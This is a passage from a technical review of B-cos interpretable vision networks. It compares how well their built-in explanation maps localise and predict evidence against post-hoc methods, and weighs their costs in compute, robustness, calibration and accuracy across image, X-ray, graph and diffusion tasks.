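B-cos explanations place most of the evidence for a class on the right object, while post-hoc explanations of standard networks often don't. On the usual test of this, the B-cos ResNet-50 scores 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients, a popular post-hoc method, scores 26.9% on the standard ResNet-50. But an explanation can highlight the right object without predicting how the class score would change if the object were missing. There is less evidence on that point, although B-cos also does better than post-hoc methods on an independent benchmark.

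### The grid pointing game

Localisation scores for B-cos networks come from the grid pointing game. The test joins images of different classes into one large image, and the explanation for a class should then fall on the one image that shows it. Each pixel p has an attribution A(p), and only the positive part, A⁺(p) = max(A(p), 0), counts. The score for the class in cell i of the grid is

Lᵢ = (sum of A⁺(p) over cell i) / (sum of A⁺(p) over the whole grid).

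If the horse is in the first cell of a 2×2 grid, and the four cells have 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution for "horse", the score is 60%. Chance level is 25% on a 2×2 grid and 11% on a 3×3 grid, which is what a map scores if it spreads its attribution evenly.

For CNNs, Böhle and colleagues built 500 image grids, each 3×3. They drew the classes at random and, for each class, used the image that the network had classified correctly with the most confidence, skipping images they had already used. They smoothed most maps over 15×15 pixels before scoring them. Without smoothing, a pixel with +5 next to one with −5 would count as 5 units of evidence, although together they contribute nothing.

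A grid of images is a much more unusual input for a transformer, whose attention layers combine the whole image, than for a CNN, whose filters each cover a small area. For transformers, Böhle and colleagues therefore used 2×2 grids and moved a window the size of one image across them in half-image steps. Four of the nine windows contain only one image, so the transformer cannot mix different images in those windows.

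### Localisation scores

The table compares the built-in explanations with Integrated Gradients. This method averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank image and the input, then multiplies the average by the input.

| Network | Chance | B-cos, built-in | B-cos, Integrated Gradients | Standard, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11% | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
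| ResNet-50 | 11% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11% | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-50, 600 epochs | 11% | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 epochs | 11% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, 600 epochs | 11% | 81.4% | 46.2% | 26.8% |
| Base transformer | 25% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Base transformer, with stem | 25% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

Among the eleven B-cos CNNs trained with the short recipe, VGG-11 scores lowest and DenseNet-161 highest. All eleven score 63 to 69 points above Integrated Gradients on the standard networks. Plain B-cos transformers score between 70% and 75%, and those with a convolutional stem score about 87%. Because chance levels differ, it helps to compare how far each network gets from chance to a perfect score. The ResNet-50 covers 89% of that distance after 90 epochs, the Base transformer with a stem 82%, and the plain Base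 transformer 66%.

Models that lose more accuracy do not localise better. The B-cos ResNet-50 lost 0.2 p.p. of accuracy and localises very well, while ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 p.p. and the plain Tiny transformer 10.3 p.p., and both score only about 70% on localisation. The stem improves both accuracy and localisation at every transformer size.

However, the longer 600-epoch recipe made the B-cos ResNet-50 3.6 p.p. more accurate but lowered its localisation score by 4.0 points. For ResNet-152, accuracy also rose by 3.6 p.p., while localisation fell by 6.0 points, from 91.3% to 85.3%. The recipe changed the image augmentation, batch size and training length together, so the cause of this trade-off is unclear.

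The size of the B-cos advantage also depends on the post-hoc method. B-cos leads Integrated Gradients by more than 60 points, but GradCAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer according to their importance for the class, did well in the same test. Böhle and colleagues object that GradCAM explains only a fraction of the network and gives much coarser maps. The grid pointing game hardly penalises coarseness and gives B-cos no credit for its fine detail, because each cell is a whole image. A blurred patch over a bird scores as well as a map that picks out its beak.

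ALOE, which trains a B-cos student to copy a foundation model's features, combines good localisation with very small losses of accuracy. Maser and colleagues report localisation scores of 78% to 83% for its students on 2×2 grids. The best post-hoc method on the teachers, AttnLRP, which traces a transformer's output score back through its layers, reached 48% to 65%. For the student of SigLIP2 Base, the paper reports 84.2% in the main text but 81.0% in the appendix. The lower figure fits the reported gain of 26.6 points over the teacher.

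Post-hoc methods also localise better on B-cos networks than on standard ones. Integrated Gradients scores 57.5% on the B-cos ResNet-50, about twice its score on the standard one. Maser and colleagues found gains of up to about 30 points when they applied Integrated Gradients and two attention-based methods to ALOE's students, though AttnLRP hardly improved. These methods don't use W(x) as their explanation, so the improvement must come partly from the networks.

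### What a high localisation score leaves open

Localisation and faithfulness are different properties. An object detector that outlined the right cell would score 100% in the grid pointing game and explain nothing about the classifier. A faithful map can also score poorly. If a network treats a dog's fur as weak evidence for "bear", a faithful map for "bear" should show some evidence on the dog, which lowers its score. Böhle and colleagues make the same point and report that scores rose when they kept only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions.

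Maser and colleagues apply this reasoning to cases where ALOE's maps are diffuse. They suggest that because the contributions add up exactly, such maps may reveal a network that relies on the background. That is plausible, but the map alone cannot establish it. Testing it would require changing the background and checking whether the class score changes.

The choice of images is another limitation. Each network is tested on the images it classifies most confidently, so two networks may be tested on different grids. The scores also may not hold for uncertain predictions, where a user may need an explanation most. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, add that image grids can differ too much from the training images, so a network may behave differently on them than on a single photograph.

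### The weights change when the image changes

The main objection to W(x)x as an explanation is that the matrix W(x) depends on the image. The contributions add up to the class score only for that image. If one pixel changes, the network computes new weights for all the others too. A contribution of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the score would fall by 3 without that pixel.

The two-layer example network with B = 2 and the input (3, 4) shows the difference. Its output is 4.7.

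| Input value | Contribution | Fall in the output when the value becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The contributions rank the two values correctly but understate how much each affects the output. Without the 4, the remaining input no longer matches the weights well, so the 3 contributes only 0.4 instead of 1.7. In other cases the contributions don't reflect an effect at all. In the single first-layer unit, for example, the second value lowers the output even though its contribution is zero.

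By this standard, an ordinary ReLU network's explanation is better in one respect. Its W(x) usually stays the same under a small enough change to the image, so it predicts the effect of that change exactly. The B-cos matrix does not predict the effect exactly, because it leaves out changes in the scaling factors. But the effect of a tiny change is little help in predicting what would happen if an object disappeared, and the linear maps of ReLU networks localise objects poorly.

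The reply to the objection is based on alignment. If units respond strongly only to inputs that resemble their weights, W(x) should show patterns the network detected in the image, and removing one of these patterns should lower the score.

Alignment makes the weights informative about what the network responded to, but it doesn't limit how much they change when part of the image is removed. Alignment is also only partial in a useful classifier. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the contributions predict the effects of actually changing the image.

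### Deleting parts of the image

The usual test is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions first and record how quickly the network loses confidence in the class. Maser and colleagues did this by setting blocks of 16×16 pixels to zero. Confidence fell faster with ALOE's built-in maps than with AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients, for both DINOv3 and SigLIP2. LIME did best on SigLIP2, which is not surprising in a deletion test because LIME itself learns from deletions, by hiding random parts of the image and fitting a simple model to the resulting scores.

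*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this kind of test. Images with missing pixels differ from the training images, so confidence may fall because the image looks strange rather than because it lacks evidence. The results are also hard to compare between networks, because they depend on how confident each network tends to be. The second problem affects the ALOE comparison, in which the built-in maps explain the student and the post-hoc maps explain the teacher. If the student loses confidence more easily when blocks are missing, its curve will fall faster even if its map is no better.

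The B-cos group's earlier deletion test, in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, used only the 250 images that each network classified correctly with the most confidence, in an attempt to make the networks comparable. Hesse and colleagues warn that such images may not be representative.

*FunnyBirds* avoids unnatural deletions by using computer-generated images. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To delete a beak, the software renders the same bird without one. The training images also include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts allow, so a bird with a deleted part resembles the training data.

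Hesse and colleagues can then compare the fall in the class score with the attribution on the missing part. They also check whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species, and whether maps for two species highlight the parts that distinguish them. They applied the framework to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, but the results may not carry over to photographs. In later work, they found that Integrated Gradients did best with a black starting image on the artificial birds but with a different one on ImageNet.

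### An independent test on ImageNet

The 2024 benchmark brings the same idea to photographs. It comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt, not from the group that developed B-cos, and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune each network for 30 epochs, with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that it gets used to missing patches.
2. Divide each validation image into 16 patches, delete one at a time, and record how far the score of the labelled class falls.
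3. Add up the attribution in each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the falls and the attributions, and average it over all 50,000 images.

A rank correlation of 1 means that the attributions and the score drops put the patches in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. If deleting three patches lowers the score by 5, 2 and 1, and their attributions are 9, 3 and 4, the attributions reverse the last two patches and the correlation is 0.5. The correlation depends only on the order, so a network can't raise it just by being more or less confident.

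A version of Integrated Gradients was the best general-purpose post-hoc method on a standard ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.25. Hesse and colleagues report that the built-in maps of the B-cos ResNet-50 scored significantly higher. This is the best available evidence against the objection about changing weights, because the test measures what happens when part of the image is removed. The test also uses the whole validation set instead of each network's easiest images.

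The other interpretable network in the benchmark, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, reached 0.797. Its design makes the task easier, because deleting one part of an image leaves the evidence from distant patches unchanged, while in a B-cos network the deletion can change the weights everywhere. But BagNet's accuracy was only 64.2% before fine-tuning and 68.4% afterwards, compared with 75.9% and 75.8% for the B-cos ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate networks they tested tended to have lower attribution scores, and they present this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

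Some of the B-cos network's advantage may come from its lack of bias terms rather than from alignment. When Hesse and colleagues used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, every post-hoc method they examined scored higher, and almost all improved again without the remaining bias terms. Isolating the effect of alignment would require comparing the B-cos network with a standard network that also has no bias terms.

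The B-cos network also loses more accuracy than a standard ResNet-50 when a patch is missing. In each image, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage. The B-cos network's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.3%, and the ResNet-50's fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. Both networks had the same kind of fine-tuning. If the B-cos network depends more on a few patches, those patches may be easier to rank.

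The benchmark's rankings hardly changed with a different random seed or a different way of filling the deleted patch, and the correlation between rankings was still 0.90 or more when the number of patches changed by a factor of four. But a test with 16 patches cannot check the fine detail within each patch, which is a main attraction of B-cos maps. Deleting single patches can also miss shared evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs, removing either may barely lower the score for "dog", although both contribute to it. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that every explanation simplifies the network and that there is no single correct way to simplify it.

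### Which explanations people prefer

People seem to like B-cos maps. Maser and colleagues asked 41 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to make 50 choices each. Each choice was between two maps for the same image, made by methods drawn at random. The workers knew the predicted class and chose the map that best helped them understand the prediction. The table gives the estimated probability that a worker would prefer ALOE's map to each alternative for the Base version of DINOv3.

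| Alternative | Probability of preferring ALOE |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 63.5% |
| AttnLRP | 70.2% |
| CheferCAM | 74.5% |
| LeGrad | 82.6% |
| LIME | 85.3% |

The study measured which maps people preferred. It didn't test whether the maps helped anyone understand the network or predict its mistakes. LIME came last in this study, although it did best in the deletion test on SigLIP2. The two results come from different models, but they are a reason not to assume that a popular map is faithful.

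### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

The explanation maps of B-cos ResNets have a visible flaw, a regular grid pattern that Böhle and colleagues attributed to the way these networks shrink the image. Arya and colleagues traced the pattern to layers that compute a convolution but keep only every second position. The flaw matters more in medicine, where a doctor may be looking for a faint shadow.

Skipping positions can create patterns that weren't in the original values, an effect called aliasing. If a row of values alternates between 1 and −1, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, which looks constant. In a B-cos network, the distortion affects both the dot products and the scaling factors, so it becomes part of W(x). The grid in the map is therefore faithful to what the network computes, and removing it requires changing the network.

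Arya and colleagues let the convolution compute every position and then shrank the result in one of two ways, both of which removed the grid pattern. BlurPool blurs the values before skipping any, which turns the alternating row into zeros. ASAP works on the frequencies to remove patterns too fine for the lower resolution.

The tests used two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the abnormal regions. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on the first collection, where the task is to detect pneumonia, averaged over 15 training runs. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the network detects. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes, and overlap compares the boxes with the area where the attribution map exceeds half its maximum.

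| Network | Accuracy | Recall | Precision of map | Overlap of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 50.6% | | |
| B-cos | 80.5% | 74.8% | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 77.5% | 21.1% | 9.6% |

The B-cos networks are less accurate here but detect far more pneumonia cases. Both differences depend on training the networks with extra pneumonia images. Without them, all three B-cos versions reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the standard network, and recall was about 56% for all four.

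After the repair, localisation overlap roughly doubled, but precision fell by 3 to 4 points. A map made of isolated bright dots covers little area, so its overlap is low even if the dots are in the right place. The higher overlap may therefore reflect smoother maps more than better-placed evidence. Arya and colleagues report that the boxes cover 11.65% of the image, so a precision of 24.1% is about twice what an even spread would give. They also write that over 50% of high-confidence activations fall inside the boxes, but no precision score in their tables is higher than 24.1%.

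Post-hoc methods do better against the built-in maps on these images than in the grid pointing game. On the unrepaired B-cos ResNet-50, GradCAM had lower precision than the built-in map (17.6%) but much higher overlap (17.3%). On the second collection, which covers 14 kinds of abnormality, GradCAM on a standard ConvNeXt-Tiny beat the built-in map of the unrepaired B-cos version on both precision (14.9% against 12.3%) and overlap (17.3% against 2.3%). A method that localises whole objects well in photographs evidently won't always localise small findings well in X-rays.

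The same tests compare the built-in map, which ignores changes in the scaling factors, with the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input, which includes them. The built-in map had higher precision in five of the six combinations of unrepaired B-cos network and dataset. Ignoring the changes therefore seems to help localisation more often than it hurts, but these results don't show which map better predicts the effect of deleting a region.

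Removing the grid from the maps can also reduce accuracy. On the second X-ray collection, the repairs lowered the B-cos ResNet-50's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with an abnormality above those without, from 53.5% to about 48%. In single ImageNet runs from random weights, they lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 p.p. for ResNet-50 and by 1.0 p.p. for DenseNet-121. This loss of about 1 p.p. adds to the average loss from switching a CNN to B-cos under the short recipe, and is roughly the same size.

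## What costs does ImageNet accuracy leave out?

B-cos networks take longer to train and run than standard ones, and they lose more accuracy on corrupted or unusual images. Across twelve pairs of networks, the B-cos versions were 2 percentage points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but about 25 points less accurate on corrupted ones. On other tasks, B-cos networks range from several points better than standard ones to eight points worse.

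### Computing time

*B-cos Networks* reports that training and inference took up to 60% longer than for standard networks of the same size. Unlike an ordinary convolution, a B-cos layer rescales each filter to length 1, computes the length of each image patch and multiplies each output by its scaling factor.

These steps need little arithmetic. A convolution with 64 input channels and 64 3×3 filters performs 36,864 multiplications at every position in the image, and the extra steps add only a few hundred. The delay more likely comes from moving data, because each extra step in a simple B-cos implementation reads the layer's whole output from memory and writes it back, while a convolution runs as one highly optimised operation.

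Böhle and colleagues therefore expected better code to reduce the overhead significantly. Some savings follow from the definition. The weights don't change after training, so a finished network can rescale its filters once instead of for every image. With B = 2, the output is y|y|/‖x‖, where y is the dot product ŵᵀx, so the layer doesn't need a general power function.

Memory use should also rise during training, because the backward pass uses the scaling factors as well as the dot products. For 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, one extra set of values takes about 51 MB for 16 images. That is much less than the 3.8 GB that a single CoDA layer's weights took up for the same number of images.

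The 60% figure understates how much longer the 2022 networks take, because it compares networks of equal size. Doubling their units also doubles the work in the convolutions, so they could take around three times as long as the architectures they replaced. Most of the newer networks avoid this doubling.

In a more recent timing from *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a B-cos DenseNet-121 classified ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in 104 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per image. Without a timing for a standard DenseNet-121 on the same hardware, this doesn't show how much of the overhead remains.

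B-cos can save time overall if every prediction needs an explanation, because computing the contribution map takes only one forward and one backward pass. *B-cos GNNs*, which applies the method to graphs such as molecules, measured 0.6 to 1.2 milliseconds per explanation. Integrated Gradients took 61 to 78 milliseconds on standard networks, and GNNExplainer, which runs a separate optimisation for each graph, took 291 to 327 milliseconds.

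This advantage depends on explaining a single number, such as a class score. The model in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* produces a 64×64-pixel image with six channels, or 24,576 numbers, and a full explanation would need a backward pass for each. Adding up the contributions first reduces this to one pass, but the result shows only how much each word of the prompt mattered, not which pixels it affected.

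### What equal computing time would do to the gap

If a B-cos network needs 60% more time per epoch, a standard network could train for 144 epochs in the time B-cos takes for 90. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, a standard Small transformer gained 2.0 percentage points of accuracy between 90 and 150 epochs when trained with RandAugment and MixUp, but almost nothing without them. At equal training time, a B-cos network's accuracy gap of 1 percentage point could therefore grow to about 3 or hardly change, depending on the training recipe.

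A standard network could also use the extra time per image for more layers. With 60% more time, it could have roughly 80 layers instead of 50. Since the standard ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% and ResNet-101 reaches 77.4%, a ResNet with 80 layers should reach about 76.9%. A gap of 1 p.p. would then become about 1.8 p.p. If better code reduced the overhead to 10%, the gap would grow by only about 0.1 p.p.

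### Robustness and calibration

Networks with similar accuracy can behave differently. In the chest X-ray study, for example, B-cos networks were less accurate overall but detected more cases of pneumonia. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers to look for such differences. Bernt Schiele, who helped develop B-cos, is a co-author. The table gives the averages for twelve B-cos networks and their standard counterparts.

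| Property | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 77% | 75% |
| Share of accuracy kept on corrupted images | 58% | 26% |
| Share kept on drawings, silhouettes and similar images | 56% | 46% |
| Share kept under adversarial attack | 7% | 2% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |
| Class balance | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Shape bias | 0.27 | 0.27 |

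The corrupted images are ImageNet photographs with faults such as heavy JPEG compression or altered contrast, at several strengths. The standard networks kept 58% of their original accuracy, so they classified about 45% of these images correctly. The B-cos networks classified about 20% correctly. On drawings, silhouettes and other images in an unfamiliar style, the standard networks were right about 43% of the time and the B-cos networks about 35%.

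An adversarial attack changes each colour value slightly, here by at most 8 steps out of 255, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The B-cos networks did worse under attack, but the difference matters little in practice because neither kind of network withstood the attacks.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that B-cos significantly worsens every property except shape bias and the number of parameters, but their threshold for significance is lenient. They report p below 0.05 for robustness, calibration and object focus, but only p below 0.2 for accuracy and class balance, which is weak evidence.

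They suggest that alignment limits what the networks can express. This could explain a general loss of accuracy, but not why the loss is so much larger on corrupted images.

The training recipe is another possible cause. Hesse and colleagues tested 19 standard architectures trained with three recipes from *ResNet strikes back*. The resulting networks kept only 4% to 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 50% for the same architectures with ordinary training. Like B-cos training, the three recipes treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the loss function may contribute. It can't be the whole explanation, because the recipes made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while the B-cos networks were less robust. Training B-cos and standard networks with the same loss and augmentation, then testing both on corrupted images, would help separate the causes.

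Networks without biases normally make the same predictions at any contrast, but the six-channel encoding no longer guarantees this. It gives dark and bright pixels different directions, so darkening an image changes the pattern the B-cos units receive instead of only scaling it down.

Calibration describes whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about each of 100 images but classifies only 75 correctly, its confidence is 15 points too high. The B-cos networks had about 3.5 times the calibration error of the standard ones. Poor calibration may be easier to fix than poor robustness, because dividing all class scores by the same number after training changes the confidence but not the predicted class or the relative size of the contributions.

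Object focus tests whether a network relies on the background. Researchers cut out the object and place it on a background from either the same class or a random one. With the random background, accuracy was about 10 points lower for the B-cos networks and 7 points lower for the standard ones. B-cos networks score far better in the grid pointing game, but that doesn't show they rely less on the background, because the game counts the background of the correct image as part of the right cell.

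The benchmark leaves out explainability because explainability depends on the explanation method as well as the network. The benchmark therefore measures some of the drawbacks of B-cos but not its main benefit.

### Other collections of photographs

In *COMiX*, Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) compared standard and B-cos transformers on ImageNet and five other datasets. They also tested their own method, COMiX, which uses the B-cos network to explain a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images.

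| Dataset | Standard | B-cos | Difference | COMiX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 77.8% | −1.1 p.p. | 74.3% |
| Cats and dogs, 37 breeds | 90.3% | 89.3% | −1.0 p.p. | 87.7% |
| Birds, 200 species | 79.6% | 79.2% | −0.4 p.p. | 74.1% |
| Cars, 196 models | 90.7% | 86.5% | −4.2 p.p. | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.1% | −0.2 p.p. | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 76.1% | −2.5 p.p. | 76.4% |

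B-cos lowers accuracy by 1.6 p.p. on average, close to the 1.1 p.p. on ImageNet, but the loss varies widely. For CNNs on the bird dataset, it ranged from 1.7 to 4.6 p.p. The figures for the standard CNNs come from another paper, so differences in training could account for part of that loss.

### What explanations in terms of concepts add to the cost

A contribution map shows where the evidence is in an image but not what it is. Two methods built on B-cos networks are designed to identify the evidence, and both reduce accuracy further.

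COMiX first finds the training image whose features are most similar to the test image's and takes its class as a first guess. It then selects the features that best distinguish that class from the others. For each of these features, it finds the training images with the closest values, and it chooses the final class by a vote over their labels. A user can see, for example, which part of a cat's head resembles which part of a cat in the training set.

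On ImageNet, COMiX is 4.6 p.p. less accurate than the standard transformer, and B-cos accounts for only 1.1 p.p. of this. Replacing the B-cos network's last layer with a vote among the three most similar training images lowers accuracy by another 2.6 p.p., and having individual features vote instead lowers it by the remaining 0.9 p.p. Most of the loss therefore comes from classifying by comparison with examples. Unlike a normal classifier, COMiX also has to search the features of the training set for every new image.

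FaCT keeps the normal classifier but inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder rewrites the features at each position as a combination of a few "concepts" (such as a wheel or the colour yellow) from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. In most versions, up to 32 concepts can be active at each position. The rest of the network receives only this reconstruction, so it loses whatever the concepts don't capture. But the class score is now exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept has its own map of the image.

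Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that this lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points relative to the B-cos network. Accuracy rises when more concepts are active, but the explanation gets longer. The component adds 4 to 8 seconds to the 104 seconds that the B-cos DenseNet-121 needs for the validation set.

FaCT's accuracy loss adds to the loss from B-cos itself. The B-cos ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs is already 1.4 percentage points behind its standard version, so a FaCT version could be up to 4.4 points behind.

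### Graphs and generated images

Graph neural networks process objects joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *B-cos GNNs* modifies an architecture in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a small network. The B-cos version replaces this small network with B-cos layers and keeps the same depth and width. The table gives both versions' average F1 scores over five seeds. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

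| Task | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Two artificial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finding patterns in random networks | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Compounds active against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Compounds that inhibit HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The losses of 8 and 6 points on the two medical tasks are larger than the variation between seeds. The gain on digits is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 0.89 to 0.90 for the standard network on the same task. GSAT, another interpretable design, lost less on the medical tasks, scoring 0.78 and 0.75, but scored only 0.43 on the random networks.

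Raising B improved accuracy at first. On the lung cancer data, the validation score rose from 0.58 at B = 1 to 0.70 at B = 2, then fell slightly at higher values of B. These networks have no other activation function, so at B = 1 they are almost linear.

B-cos layers are harder to use in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* puts these layers into Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and reports lower image quality.

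Some of that loss comes from other changes the researchers made to get clearer explanations. They left out the component that compresses images, which limited the images to 64×64 pixels. They replaced the usual text encoding with a separate vector for each piece of a word, so that context from other words could not blur the explanation. They also had the model predict the clean image instead of the noise. A B-cos version that kept the usual text encoder and noise prediction produced visibly better images. All the models were trained on only 100,000 images of five subjects, so it is hard to tell how large the loss would be at normal scale.

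### The distance to the best classifiers

Most of the results so far compare a B-cos network with a standard one of the same design, and many of those designs are old. Hesse and colleagues rank the standard ResNet-50 214th of their 326 models when they combine all nine properties. Their top-ranked model, the transformer EVA02-B/14, reaches 88% accuracy with 87 million parameters. The plain B-cos Base transformer has the same number of parameters and reaches 74.4%, but its standard version is only 0.9 p.p. better. Most of the difference from EVA02 therefore comes from training and data, including pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

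Two results from 2026 allow a more current comparison. *ViT-5* reaches 86.0%, and the strongest SigLIP2 model that ALOE copied reaches 88.6%, though neither is necessarily the highest accuracy anyone has reached. The best B-cos network trained from scratch, a ResNet-152, reaches 80.2%, which is 5.8 percentage points below *ViT-5* and 8.4 below the SigLIP2 model.

The B-cos ResNet-152 is 8.4 p.p. less accurate than SigLIP2, but only 2.1 p.p. less accurate than the standard ResNet-152. The other 6.3 p.p. is the gap between the standard ResNet-152 and SigLIP2. Someone who needs both high accuracy and a built-in explanation would do better to convert a strong model to B-cos, since ALOE's B-cos copy of SigLIP2 is only 0.3 p.p. less accurate than the original.
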